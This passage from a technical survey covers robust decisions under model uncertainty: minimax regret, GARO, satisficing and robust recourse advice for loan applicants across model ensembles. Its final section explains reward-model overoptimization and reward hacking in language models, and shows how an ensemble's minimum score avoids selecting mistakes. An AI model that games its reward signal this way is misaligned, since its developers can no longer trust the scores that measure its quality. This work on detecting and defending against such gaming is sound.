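- Minimizing the worst loss has a regret of up to about $\sqrt{m}\,\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where $m$ is the number of outputs. This is for problems with at least as many features as outputs.
- Minimizing the largest regret has a regret of order $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, and no method can improve on that rate.
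- Least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients (the square of their matrix's largest singular value) achieves the same rate and is simpler to compute.

Here $\kappa$ measures the problem's sensitivity and is large when the coefficients are large or when the noise is large compared with the least variable feature. The worst-case rule does badly when noise is spread over many outputs. That noise adds a constant to the loss that cancels out of the regret, but it still changes which coefficients minimize the worst-case loss. If the noise is concentrated in a few outputs, the worst-case rule matches the best rate, and for small enough $\varepsilon$ all four methods do.

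In simulations where the total number of features and outputs rose from 20 to 400, the worst-case rule's regret grew roughly with the square root of that number, while the regret of the last two methods stayed flat. Nietert and Kuhn then kept the true shift fixed and varied the $\varepsilon$ they gave each method. The penalty worked best when the assumed shift was too small, minimax regret worked best for most overestimates, and ordinary least squares worked best when the assumed shift was far too large. So a decision maker who uses regret still needs a set of about the right size.

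### An option nobody would choose

A long-standing objection to minimax regret is that removing an option the decision maker would not have chosen can change which of the others they choose. Another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows this with three predictors and two possible distributions. Their small constant is set to 0.05 here.

| Predictor | Loss under distribution 1 | Loss under distribution 2 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, predictor 1 removed |
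|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | not available |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.55 | **0.05** |

When all three predictors are available, predictor 2 has the smallest maximum regret. Removing predictor 1 raises the best possible loss under distribution 1 from 0 to 0.5, and predictor 3 is then far better by this measure. Agarwal and Zhang use the example to show that the worst-case rule sometimes leads to the better choice. It leads to predictor 3 in both cases, which they call arguably the right answer because predictor 3 is nearly as good as predictor 2 under distribution 1 and much better under distribution 2.

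Someone who cares about missed opportunities can reply that predictor 1 is relevant, because it shows that a loss of 0 was possible under distribution 1. That view is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on which options the analyst listed, much as the average rule depends on how the analyst listed the models. The worst-case rule doesn't have this problem. A sensible precaution is to repeat the calculation without the options that nobody is seriously considering. In the loan example, removing any one of the other four amounts doesn't change the applicant's choice to add 4.

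### Computing the largest regret

For a finite ensemble, minimizing worst-case regret takes only slightly more work than minimizing worst-case loss. The extra step is to find the lowest achievable loss under each model, which requires solving one ordinary optimization per model. Subtracting that minimum from the model's losses gives the regrets, which replace the losses in the ceiling program.

The largest regret is much harder to find when the models form a continuous region. If the loss is linear in the uncertain quantities, finding an action's worst loss means maximizing a linear function over the region, which is easy for simple shapes. Regret also subtracts the best possible loss, which is the minimum of many linear functions. The difference is a convex function that can peak at many corners of the region, so a search that only climbs can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Kurtz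 and van Parys note that minimax regret is intractable even for some problems that would be simple linear programs without uncertainty.

Researchers have found ways around this for particular problems. Nietert and Kuhn reduce their regression problem exactly to a convex one. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) prove that computing the regret is NP-hard even when the loss is the maximum of a few linear functions, a case where the worst loss is tractable. They replace the regret with a convex approximation, which was close to the exact answer in every test where they could compute both.

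We can also measure regret against someone who knows the outcome itself, such as tomorrow's sales, instead of someone who knows only the true distribution. The problem then becomes an ordinary worst-case problem with a modified loss, but nobody could match the benchmark. Control engineers often use this version, comparing a controller with one that knows every future disturbance. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that controllers designed this way can be less conservative and perform more evenly across the set, but may have a higher worst-case expected cost.

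### Bolder than the nominal decision

Minimax regret can make people less careful than they would be if they trusted the nominal model, although they usually expect a robust rule to make them more careful. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.10 and sells them at 2. The seller predicts that demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and guards against every distribution within a distance of 10 from that prediction, using the same distance as Nietert and Kuhn.

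| Rule | Copies ordered | Lowest expected profit in the set | Highest expected profit in the set | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the prediction | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case rule | 111.54 | **167.57** | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | **206.39** | **3.07** |

The worst-case rule leads to the smallest order and minimax regret to the largest. The worst-case order raises the lowest expected profit by only 0.21 over trusting the prediction, but its largest regret is nearly three times that of the minimax-regret order. An unsold copy costs 0.10 and a missed sale costs 1.90, so a seller who is unsure about demand has good reason to order more.

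The argument against regret is stronger in the delivery-hub example from Kurtz and van Parys, where frustration grows with the square of a customer's distance from the hub. The regret of a hub location is the squared distance between the hub and the customers' average location, because no hub can avoid the loss from customers being spread around their average. To minimize worst-case regret, the company therefore puts the hub at the centre of all the average locations it considers possible. If the territory has no boundary, this is where it would put the hub if it trusted the forecast, so it gets no extra protection. In their example with a bounded territory, the regret-minimizing hub was worse than the forecast-based hub both when the forecast was right and in the worst case, at every size of forecast error.

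Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the direction of the adjustment ought to depend on what there is to gain and lose. With a higher purchase price, the newspaper seller who minimizes regret becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows. But they also prove results that limit what one should expect from regret. When the loss is smooth and the nominal problem has a single best decision, a small amount of uncertainty gives a regret minimizer almost no reason to move from it. For one class of quadratic losses the nominal decision minimizes the largest regret however large the set is. They conclude that minimax regret is no blanket replacement for the nominal decision. (The quadratic result doesn't cover the regression problem above, where uncertain features multiply the coefficients and ordinary least squares can do very badly.)

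Regret alone is not enough for a decision maker who needs to avoid a ruinous loss. A bound on regret only limits how far the loss can exceed the best possible loss, which may itself be ruinous.

### Staying close to someone who knows the size of the error

Every rule for a region needs a size for that region, and the provable error bounds of modern predictors are often too loose to supply a useful one. Kurtz and van Parys call such predictions *wild*. They propose comparing the decision maker with a rival who uses the worst-case rule and knows how large the prediction error could be. Let $P_\gamma$ be the set of possibilities within a distance $\gamma$ of the prediction, and $f(x,p)$ the cost of action $x$ if the truth is $p$. The *adversarial regret* of $x$ at size $\gamma$ is

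$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(x,p) \;-\; \min_{x'} \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(x',p)$$

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (GARO) finds the action $x$ with the smallest $\alpha$ for which $A(x,\gamma) \le \alpha\,\phi(\gamma)$ at every error size $\gamma$ in a range. The user chooses the function $\phi$, which sets how much the allowed gap may grow with the error size. With $\phi = 1$, GARO minimizes the largest gap over the range.

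Suppose a company can split a shipment between two carriers. At the forecast fuel price, carrier 1 charges 10 and carrier 2 charges 12. For each unit that the fuel price is above the forecast, carrier 1 charges 4 more and carrier 2 charges 1 more. Their charges fall at the same rates if the price is below the forecast. The forecast could be wrong by up to 2 in either direction. A rival who knew the actual fuel price would use carrier 1 if it was less than two thirds of a unit above the forecast, and carrier 2 otherwise.

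| Rule | Share sent with carrier 1 | Gap to the rival if the forecast is exact | Gap if the error could be 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | all | 0 | 4 |
| Worst-case rule for errors up to 2 | none | 2 | 0 |
| Minimax regret for errors up to 2 | two thirds | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| GARO with φ = 1 | one third | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The company that minimizes regret leans towards carrier 1 because carrier 2 would cost it 8 more if fuel were 2 cheaper than forecast. Adversarial regret doesn't count savings missed in good cases, so GARO is more cautious. The gap at intermediate errors never exceeds the larger of the two gaps in the table. Kurtz and van Parys prove that checking the two ends of the range is enough whenever $\phi$ is concave and the worst cost rises linearly with $\gamma$. In general, one has to check many sizes.

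In the delivery-hub example, GARO with $\phi = 1$ selects a location that neither the worst-case rule nor minimax regret selects for any set size, and its gap to the rival is at most about 0.046. If customers can be arbitrarily far away, the gap is unbounded for every location, and the user has to let the allowance grow at least as fast as the square of the error. GARO finds the best available guarantee, but that guarantee may still be poor.

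GARO also extends a method that Oleg Lepskii published in the early 1990s for estimating a quantity from data of unknown quality. Kurtz and van Parys show that in this special case, with high probability, the error of GARO's estimate is at most twice the error margin possible if the data's quality were known, apart from a small adjustment to the confidence level.

The experiments tested the method on simulated purchasing problems in which a buyer must meet a total requirement across 50 goods as cheaply as possible while prices are uncertain. They covered three kinds of price data, with 25 combinations of problem and dataset for each. For normally distributed prices, the worst-case rule best balanced average and worst cost when the set of prices it guarded against was very small. These sets contained none of the training or test prices, so the worst-case guarantee covered none of the data.

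GARO's guarantee applies at every distance in the chosen range and was tighter across nearly all the test data. With an allowance of $(1+\gamma)^q$ and $q \ge 0.5$, GARO gave better combinations of average and worst cost than the other methods. Minimax regret either gave the nominal decision or did very badly. When the cheapest goods had the most uncertain prices, GARO with $q \ge 1$ had a lower average cost than the nominal decision. For prices with rare extreme values, GARO again had the best balance of average and worst cost, but with $q \ge 1$ its worst costs were higher than most other methods' worst costs.

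These comparisons favour GARO somewhat. Exact regret was too hard to compute, so the researchers minimized regret only over prices in the training data. GARO took about six seconds on the normally distributed prices, compared with about one second or less for the other methods.

### A target cost instead of a set

*Satisficing* is another way to avoid choosing a set. The decision maker names a cost that would be acceptable if the prediction were right, then finds the action whose cost rises above that target most slowly as the prediction error grows. With target $f_0$, distance $d$ and prediction $p_0$, the method finds the smallest $\alpha$ for which some action $x$ satisfies

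$$f(x,p) \le f_0 + \alpha\, d(p_0,p) \quad \text{for every possible } p$$

If the shipping company accepts a cost of 11 at the forecast fuel price, it sends half the shipment with each carrier. Its cost is then at most 11 plus 2.5 for each unit of forecast error.

Kurtz and van Parys argue that satisficing is usually the worst-case rule in another form. They prove that if the cost is convex in the action and concave in the uncertain quantities, and some technical conditions hold, at least one satisficing solution is also a worst-case solution for some set size. In the shipping example, that size is two thirds, at which both carriers have the same worst-case cost and every split is equally good. In the delivery-hub example, a target 4% above the nominal cost gave the same location as the worst-case rule with a set of size 0.1. Satisficing did nearly as well as GARO on normally distributed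 prices, but its results depended heavily on the target.

Satisficing is still useful despite the equivalence. A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a distance between probability distributions, and the satisficing guarantee holds at every error, whereas the worst-case rule guarantees nothing outside its set. But the satisficing guarantee can be impossible to meet. If the territory in the hub example is unbounded, no location satisfies the condition for any $\alpha$.

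*Globalized* robust optimization lies between the two. The full guarantee holds within a set and weakens gradually for possibilities outside it. The decision maker has to choose both the set and the rate at which the guarantee weakens.

### A menu of guarantees

Regret compares a decision's result with the best result possible under each model. A model under which a much better result was possible can therefore produce a large regret and strongly influence someone who minimizes regret. Sturt's method uses the best possible result in the opposite way, by letting the decision maker rule out such a model if they believe that nobody could have done that well.

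His main example is a shop with four products that earn $2, $10, $31 and $40 per sale. The shop has tried two selections. When it offered the $10 and $31 products, half the customers bought each, for an average of $20.50 per customer. When it offered the $2, $31 and $40 products, half bought the $2 product and half the $40 one, for an average of $21. Many models of customer preferences fit these data, and no new selection beats $21 under all of them.

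The parent company suspects, though, that the shop's manager knows the local customers and has not missed a vastly better selection. For each possible ceiling on the best achievable revenue, Sturt removes the models that would exceed the ceiling and computes a selection's lowest revenue under the rest. He calls the resulting graph a *nominal curve*. For a new selection with the $10, $31 and $40 products, it includes these points:

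| Best achievable revenue per customer | Guaranteed revenue of the new selection | Change from $21 |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | $20.50 | −2.4% |
| At most $33.78 | $21.00 | 0 |
| At most $30 | $22.10 | +5.2% |
| At most $23.88 | $23.88 | +13.7% |

The company can compare the curves of several selections and judge which ceilings are believable, without committing to one in advance. The new selection beats the old one if the old one was within about 38% of the best possible. Otherwise, the company loses at most 2.4%.

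Sturt proves that, under certain conditions, the largest possible gain in the guarantee equals what a decision maker would gain by moving after an opponent instead of before. The gain is therefore zero wherever the minimax theorem holds, including problems with convex losses and convex sets. It can be large when the decision maker must pick one item from a list, as in the choice between a payslip and a tax return. In such cases, the right belief can give a single action as good a guarantee as choosing at random would give without that belief.

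The theorem requires a convex set of models, so it doesn't cover an ensemble that leaves out blends of its models. Suppose someone must bet on whether a number is positive or negative, and wins its absolute value if right and loses it if wrong. If the number could be anything from −1 to 1, either bet could lose 1. Believing that no bet could win more than 0.2 restricts the number to between −0.2 and 0.2, which limits the loss to 0.2. But if the ensemble has only two models, with the number equal to −1 in one and 1 in the other, the best possible win is 1 in both. The belief then doesn't help, because no ceiling on the best win can exclude one model without the other.

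Sturt adapts the idea behind globalized robustness for a decision maker who believes the best achievable revenue is at most $\eta$ but might be wrong. If the belief is right, the decision maker is guaranteed revenue $v$. If it is wrong, the guarantee falls by $\lambda$ for each dollar by which the best achievable revenue exceeds $\eta$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary worst-case rule, and as $\lambda$ grows the guarantee approaches the one that relies entirely on the ceiling $\eta$.

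## Recommendations to rejected applicants that must satisfy every model

In the loan example, the applicant could change only one thing and knew the threshold of every model. A real applicant has an income, debts, a credit history and perhaps twenty other recorded features, and relies on the bank for advice about what to change. This advice, known as *algorithmic recourse*, often takes the form of a *counterfactual explanation*, which is a version of the application, as close as possible to the real one, that the model would have approved. Write $x$ for the current application, $x'$ for the changed one, $c$ for the cost of the change and $m$ for the model's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The usual method solves

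$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x') \ge 0.5$$

Methods usually measure the effort a recommendation requires by the distance between the two applications, which captures it only roughly. A useful method must also rule out changes that nobody can make. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, describe a recommendation on German credit data that involved changing the applicant's age. When they fixed age and limited the number of changes, the method recommended a smaller and shorter loan instead.

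As explained at the start, the cheapest change moves the application only just across one model's boundary, where another model may well reject it.

In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) measured how often recommendations still work after a model is retrained. They trained one model on the original German Credit data and another on a later release that corrected coding errors. Recommendations from a standard method always worked under the first model, but only 54% worked under the second. The figure was 31% for small-business loans, where the second model was trained on data from a different period, and 29% for student grades, where the data came from a different school.

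### Twenty networks and an adjustable constraint

Noorani and colleagues look for one recommendation that suits as many models in an ensemble as possible. They want a low cost and a low loss under the worst model, where the loss under model $i$ is $1 - m_i(x')$. A loss of 0.5 or less therefore means approval. They minimize the cost and keep the worst loss below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i \{1 - m_i(x')\} < \tau, \quad m_r(x') \ge 0.5$$

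Here $m_r$ is a reference model that has to approve in any case. With $\tau = 0.5$, the constraint amounts to joint validity. They then replace the maximum with entropic risk, the exponential average described earlier. For $N$ equally weighted models the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{\theta} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N e^{\theta (1 - m_i(x'))} \right) < \tau$$

This follows the paper's definition of entropic risk. The paper's formula for a finite ensemble has $1 - \theta m_i(x')$ in the exponent, which looks like a misprint. When $\theta$ is close to 0, the constraint only requires the average score to exceed $1-\tau$. When $\theta$ is large, the worst model matters most. Setting $\tau = 1$ removes the constraint.

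The algorithm first picks a reference model at random and finds the closest application that this model approves. It then moves the application in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the entropic risk fastest, until the risk is below $\tau$ or it reaches the step limit. The second stage ignores cost, so the result need not be the lowest-cost change that meets the constraint. The costs in the table below may therefore overstate the minimum cost of robustness.

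The researchers trained 20 neural networks of the same design on each dataset, leaving out a different random set of rows each time. They left out 100 of 670 rows for German Credit and 1,000 of 7,844 for HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit. All features run from 0 to 1 and the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, so a cost of 1 is equivalent to moving one feature across its whole range. The table gives the average cost, with the average validity in brackets.

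| Threshold τ | German Credit, θ = 0.1 | German Credit, θ = 10 | HELOC, θ = 0.1 | HELOC, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no constraint) | 1.11 (58%) | 1.13 (59%) | 0.89 (76%) | 0.88 (75%) |
| 0.7 | 1.45 (66%) | 3.03 (97%) | 0.98 (83%) | 1.29 (93%) |
| 0.5 | 1.73 (77%) | 3.39 (100%) | 1.07 (87%) | 1.37 (95%) |
| 0.3 | 2.20 (87%) | 3.46 (100%) | 1.18 (92%) | 1.41 (96%) |
| 0.1 | not reported | not reported | 1.38 (97%) | 1.49 (97%) |

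On German Credit, a recommendation that every network approves requires about three times as much change from the applicant as the unconstrained one. The last points of validity require the most change per point. Raising validity from 58% to 87% adds 1.09 to the size of the change, and raising it from 87% to 100% adds at least another 1.19. On HELOC, the required changes are much smaller across the whole range. On a third dataset, which predicts whether adults earn more than $50,000, the unconstrained recommendations already had a validity of 89%, and reaching 99% required only 15% more change.

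Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much the applicant values approval. Suppose each of the 20 networks is equally likely to make the decision, and approval is worth $V$ in units of cost. The applicant then wants to minimize the cost plus $V$ times the chance of refusal. Based on the average figures for German Credit, the unconstrained recommendation is better if $V$ is below about 3, and the recommendation that secures approval from every network is better only if $V$ is above about 12. On HELOC, the strictest threshold is worth its cost once $V$ is above about 4.

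The choice of $\theta$ mattered less than the choice of $\tau$. On German Credit, $\theta = 0.1$ with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\theta = 10$ with $\tau = 0.9$ both gave 77% validity, at costs of 1.73 and 1.71. On HELOC, the low $\theta$ gave 92% validity at a cost of 1.18, and the high $\theta$ gave 93% at a cost of 1.29. An average constraint did about as well as one that concentrates on the worst model, probably because networks trained on nearly the same data include no extreme outlier like model E.

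There are reasons to be cautious about some of the results. The averages leave out applicants for whom the algorithm ran out of steps, who are likely to be the hardest cases under strict settings. One HELOC figure also conflicts with the bound given earlier for entropic risk. With 20 models, $\theta = 10$ and $\tau = 0.1$, no model's loss can exceed 0.4, so all 20 networks should approve. The reported validity is 97%, so the experiment must have departed from the formula somewhere. Noorani and colleagues also write that validity rises when the ensemble shrinks from 20 networks to 10, but in their table it stays the same or falls by a point.

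### What a fixed budget can achieve

Jabbari fixes the applicant's budget instead of the required validity. There may be no change within that budget that satisfies every model, so Jabbari uses ORPM, the reweighting procedure described earlier, to look for the change within the budget that maximizes the lowest score across the models.

How well ORPM finds the best change for a given set of weights depends on the type of model. For logistic regressions, Jabbari can bound how far the answer is from the best one. For decision trees, a solver searches through combinations of branches and gives a similar but often loose bound. For neural networks, ORPM uses a local search with no guarantee. In practice, ORPM often found valid recommendations long before its accuracy could be certified. With 12 decision trees on data about Polish companies, 88.5% of recommendations were jointly valid after 100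 rounds, although none had reached the target for certified accuracy.

The experiments covered people whom at least half of the models rejected. Features such as age stay fixed. The cost is the straight-line distance in standardized features, so changing one feature by one standard deviation has a cost of 1. These costs aren't comparable with those of Noorani and colleagues.

Jabbari distinguishes two reasons why satisfying many models is hard. A single model may be out of an applicant's reach, or the models may require different changes. Suppose one model requires 3 more in savings and another requires 3 less debt. An applicant with a budget of 3 can satisfy either model but not both, because the combined change has a length of about 4.2. The second problem can't arise in the original loan example, where savings are the only feature, because an amount that satisfies the strictest model satisfies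 the rest.

The table shows the success rates on German Credit with a budget of 2.

| | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the budget can meet, taking one model at a time | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Applicants who could satisfy every model, with a separate change for each | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| Applicants who could satisfy every model with one change | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Applicants for whom ORPM succeeded | 57.1% | 53.4% |

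With linear models, the main obstacle is that over a third of applicants face at least one model they can't satisfy within the budget. Requiring the same change for all 24 models lowers success by only another 7 points. With trees, nearly every applicant could satisfy each tree with a separate change, but requiring a single change lowers success by 41 points. A tree approves applications inside boxes defined by cutoffs on a few features, and the boxes nearest an applicant often don't overlap from one tree to another.

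In both cases, ORPM found almost every solution that existed, so a better algorithm could hardly have raised the success rate. A larger budget did raise it. With a budget of 5, ORPM succeeded for 99.7% of applicants with the linear models and 98.4% with the trees, but a change of 5 standard deviations is a lot to ask of anyone. The gains from a larger budget can also level off. With five trees on COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, success rose from 62.5% at a budget of 2 to 76.5% at 5, and then only to 78.5% at 10.

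### Models outside the ensemble

A bank's next model will probably not be in the ensemble. To see whether recommendations also work on new models, Jabbari computed them for 12 neural networks and tested them on 50 new ones of the same design, trained from different starting values and on different selections of features. MinL2, one of the methods compared, finds the smallest change that all 12 networks approve. The table gives joint validity, the share of recommendations that every network in the group approved.

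| Dataset and budget | MinL2, 12 original networks | MinL2, 50 new networks | ORPM, 12 original networks | ORPM, 50 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 3 | 92% | 0% | 92% | 90% |
| Polish companies, 3 | 94% | 0% | 94% | 88% |
| Income in California, 7.5 | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, 3 | 94% | 0% | 94% | 20% |

The smallest change that satisfies all 12 original networks almost never satisfied all the new ones, because it stops at the boundary of the strictest original network. ORPM uses the budget to raise the lowest score, so its recommendations usually lie well inside the approval region. The extra distance is unnecessary for the original networks, but it makes the recommendation far more likely to work on new ones.

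Approval from all 50 networks is a harsh test, though. Suppose each model has only a savings threshold, as in the loan example, and all the thresholds come from the same random process. The smallest amount of savings that satisfies 12 models is the highest of their thresholds. There is a 12/13, or 92%, chance that one new model's threshold is no higher than that, but a 12/62, or 19%, chance that this holds for all of 50 new models. An applicant who will face a single new model therefore has much better prospects than the joint figures suggest. With many features, the smallest sufficient change can lie on several boundaries at once, which gives a new model more ways to reject it.

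### Guarding against a region of models

The alternative to testing on new models is to guard against a whole region of them from the start. Turbal and colleagues use the region of models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. For a linear score with coefficients $b$ and best-fitting coefficients $\hat b$, they approximate it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b - \hat b)^\top H (b - \hat b) \le \epsilon$$

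where $\epsilon$ is how much worse the fit may be. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the coefficients move away from $\hat b$. This region is an *ellipsoid*, a stretched sphere that is long in the directions where the data say little about the coefficients.

The lowest score in the region has a simple formula. Let $u = H^{1/2}(b - \hat b)$, which can be any vector no longer than $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Changing the coefficients changes the score by the product of $u$ and $H^{-1/2}x'$. This is lowest when $u$ has its full length and points in the opposite direction to $H^{-1/2}x'$, so the lowest score is

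$$\hat b^\top x' - \sqrt{2\epsilon \, x'^\top H^{-1} x'}$$

The square root is the safety margin, and it is larger for features whose coefficients the data determine poorly. Suppose savings and years at the current address both have a best-fitting coefficient of 1. The data determine the savings coefficient well ($H = 4$) and the address coefficient poorly ($H = 0.04$), and $\epsilon = 0.02$. Starting from zero on both, adding 3 to savings gives a lowest score of 2.7, while adding 3 years at the same address gives a lowest score of 0, because some models in the region have an address coefficient of 0. The recommendation therefore favours savings.

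Turbal and colleagues prove that the required change gets strictly longer as $\epsilon$ grows. For neural networks, their method allows only the last layer to vary. In tests on home-equity data, its recommendations always satisfied every network retrained from new random starting values, at an average distance of 3.53. Those of a competing method, T:Rex, did so 83% of the time, at a distance of 3.12. Guarding against networks with deliberately perturbed weights required a distance of 5.06, or 43% more. T:Rex's recommendations, at a distance of 2.77, never satisfied all of those networks.

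Jabbari compared the two approaches on 24 linear models and then on 50 new ones. Both groups came from an ellipsoid of this kind, so they are the type of model ElliCE guards against.

| Dataset and budget | ORPM, 24 original models | ORPM, 50 new models | ElliCE, 24 original models | ElliCE, 50 new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 2 | 59.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| COMPAS, 5 | 94.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
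| German Credit, 2 | 57.0% | 35.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| German Credit, 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.0% |

ElliCE did better on new models for COMPAS and for Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on loan defaults. On the other four datasets, including German Credit, ORPM did at least as well. ORPM probably benefited because its 24 models came from the same kind of region as the new ones. German Credit has 67 input columns and only 600 rows in this experiment, so the data probably leave many coefficients uncertain, and the margin ElliCE requires may be too large to reach within a budget of 5. The Give Me Some Credit result is striking but has little practical meaning, because a budget of 50 standard deviations takes the applicant far beyond any real application. At that distance, small differences between coefficients can produce large differences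 in score.

### Margins that buy nothing

ROAR, introduced by Upadhyay and colleagues, guards against a simpler set of models, those whose coefficients have shifted by up to a fixed amount. It alternates between finding the shift that most harms the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to reduce that harm. In the German Credit experiment with corrected data, it raised validity under the new model from 54% to 94% and the cost from 1.02 to 3.13. With the student grades, validity rose from 29% to only 67%, and the cost from 8.37 to 10.88.

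Part of ROAR's extra cost is avoidable, because it comes from a poor search and gives no added protection. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, point out that ROAR's optimization problem is not convex even for linear models, so a step-by-step search can stop at a poor answer. They found a way to solve the problem exactly. Their objective, which they call the price, is the loss under the worst model in the region plus a multiple of the cost of the change. ROAR's price was 21% to 100% above the optimum for the same region on German Credit, and up to 26 times the optimum on small-business loans.

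The shape of the region also matters. If every coefficient can shift by $\alpha$ at once, the score can fall by $\alpha \sum_j |x'_j|$. If the shifts can add up to only $\alpha$ in total, the worst case puts the whole shift on the largest feature, and the score falls by $\alpha \max_j |x'_j|$. With seven features, each equal to 1, the first loss is seven times the second. Soyster's rule and a budget of errors differ in the same way. Kyaw and colleagues solved both versions exactly on German Credit and found that the price was 14% to 210% higher with separate limits than with a limit on the total. (They state their exact method for a wider family of limits, but the argument that the worst case changes only one coefficient holds only for a limit on the total.) Whether the higher price is wasteful depends on how the bank's models change. If retraining moves many coefficients at once, an applicant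 protected only against a small total shift may be refused.

Better information about the bank's next model can also reduce the margin. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) does this with a possibly wrong prediction of that model. Kyaw and colleagues object that this work offers no concrete way to make such predictions.

When the ensemble is fixed and known, an applicant needs no margin beyond joint validity, and Noorani and colleagues consider methods for unknown changes excessive in that case. If the bank decides by majority vote among 20 networks, the applicant needs approval from only 11, so even joint validity is more than necessary. A margin is useful when the ensemble is a sample of the models the bank might use, as in the tests on new networks.

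### Who pays for robustness

Requiring every model to approve a recommendation can widen the gap in approval rates between groups of people. Suppose each of 12 models independently approves 97% of the recommendations for one group and 95% for another. All 12 then approve 69% for the first group and 54% for the second, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 15.

Jabbari found something similar with 12 decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. With a budget of 1, people under 40 succeeded less often than older people, by 6.7 points when each tree counted separately and by 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy all the trees. Under that requirement, the gap was 16.4 points with 6 trees and 33.5 points with 24. ORPM had the same gap as the best possible recommendations, so the difference comes from the requirement and not from a flaw in the algorithm.

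A bigger budget doesn't reliably narrow the gaps. With 24 linear models, the age gap on Give Me Some Credit fell from 36.7 to 19.6 points as the budget rose from 5 to 10, but the gap between women and men on COMPAS rose from 7.0 to 16.5 points as it rose from 1 to 2. Many of the confidence intervals are wide. A gap can also be small because few people in either group succeed. With neural networks on Give Me Some Credit, the gap was zero and only 10% of each group succeeded.

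### Deciding the refusal and the advice together

All these methods take the rejection as given. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, propose that a bank with several models should decide on the prediction and the advice together. Suppose models 1 to 3 reject an application and models 4 and 5 approve it, so the bank rejects it by majority vote. For each rejecting model, there is a smallest change to the application that would make that model approve it. But model 2 would still reject the application after the change for model 1 or model 3, and model 1 would still reject it after the change for model 2. If the bank considers only these three changes and requires one that all three models accept, it has no advice to give the applicant.

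Their method, *argumentative ensembling*, treats every model and every recommended change as an argument. Two models conflict if their predictions differ. A model and a change conflict if the model would still reject the applicant after the change. The method chooses the largest group of models, each together with its own change, that has no internal conflicts and can counter every attack from outside it. If the bank ranks the models by accuracy or simplicity, a lower-ranked model can't attack a higher-ranked one.

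In the example, models 1 and 3 accept each other's changes and so form a group, as do models 4 and 5. If model 1 has the lowest rank and model 5 outranks model 3, the group with models 1 and 3 can't defend itself against model 5, so the method chooses models 4 and 5 and the bank approves the application, against the majority. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chosen group always contains at least one model and one change, and that every model in it accepts every change in it. To get this, they give up the guarantee that the majority wins.

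The effect on accuracy was small. With 30 neural networks on the home-equity data, the method was right in 71.0% of cases without ranking the models, compared with 71.6% for majority vote. Ranking the models by accuracy raised the method's accuracy to 72.8%, but the researchers ranked them using the test cases, so the improvement is probably overstated.

The guarantee covers only the models in the chosen group. When the applicant returns with a changed application, the bank would run the method again and might choose a different group, so the applicant can rely on the advice only if the bank also promises to honour it. Upadhyay and colleagues say it is critical that a lender can approve a new application that fully follows its advice. If the bank in the loan example made that promise while it was using model B, the applicant could add 3 instead of 12 and still be sure of the loan. The bank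 would sometimes have to lend to people whom its newer model rejects, but the bank decides when to change models.

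## Training language models against several reward models

A bank's models score loan applications. A *reward model* scores the answers that a language model writes, as a substitute for a human judge. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

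$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The training usually includes a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

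A reward model's scores are only roughly right. Mild optimization against them improves a language model's answers, but with further optimization the score keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring.

### Optimization finds the mistakes

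The loan applicant had five amounts to choose from, but a language model has a practically unlimited choice of answers, and optimization picks out the ones that a reward model scores too highly. Suppose 95% of a language model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and 5% are bad, with a true reward of 0. Five reward models score every answer correctly, except that each gives a 10 to a different fifth of the bad answers.

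An answer picked at random is bad 5% of the time. The best of 100 answers under a single reward model is bad 63% of the time, which is the chance that the 100 include one of that model's mistakes. Choosing by the average of the five scores raises this to 99%, because a bad answer with one score of 10 and four of 0 averages 2, higher than any good answer. Choosing by the minimum score gives a good answer whenever the 100 include one, because the minimum is 0 for every bad answer and 1 for every good one.

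Averaging the scores of five reward models divides one model's mistake by five. If the mistaken score is below 5, the average works as well as the minimum.

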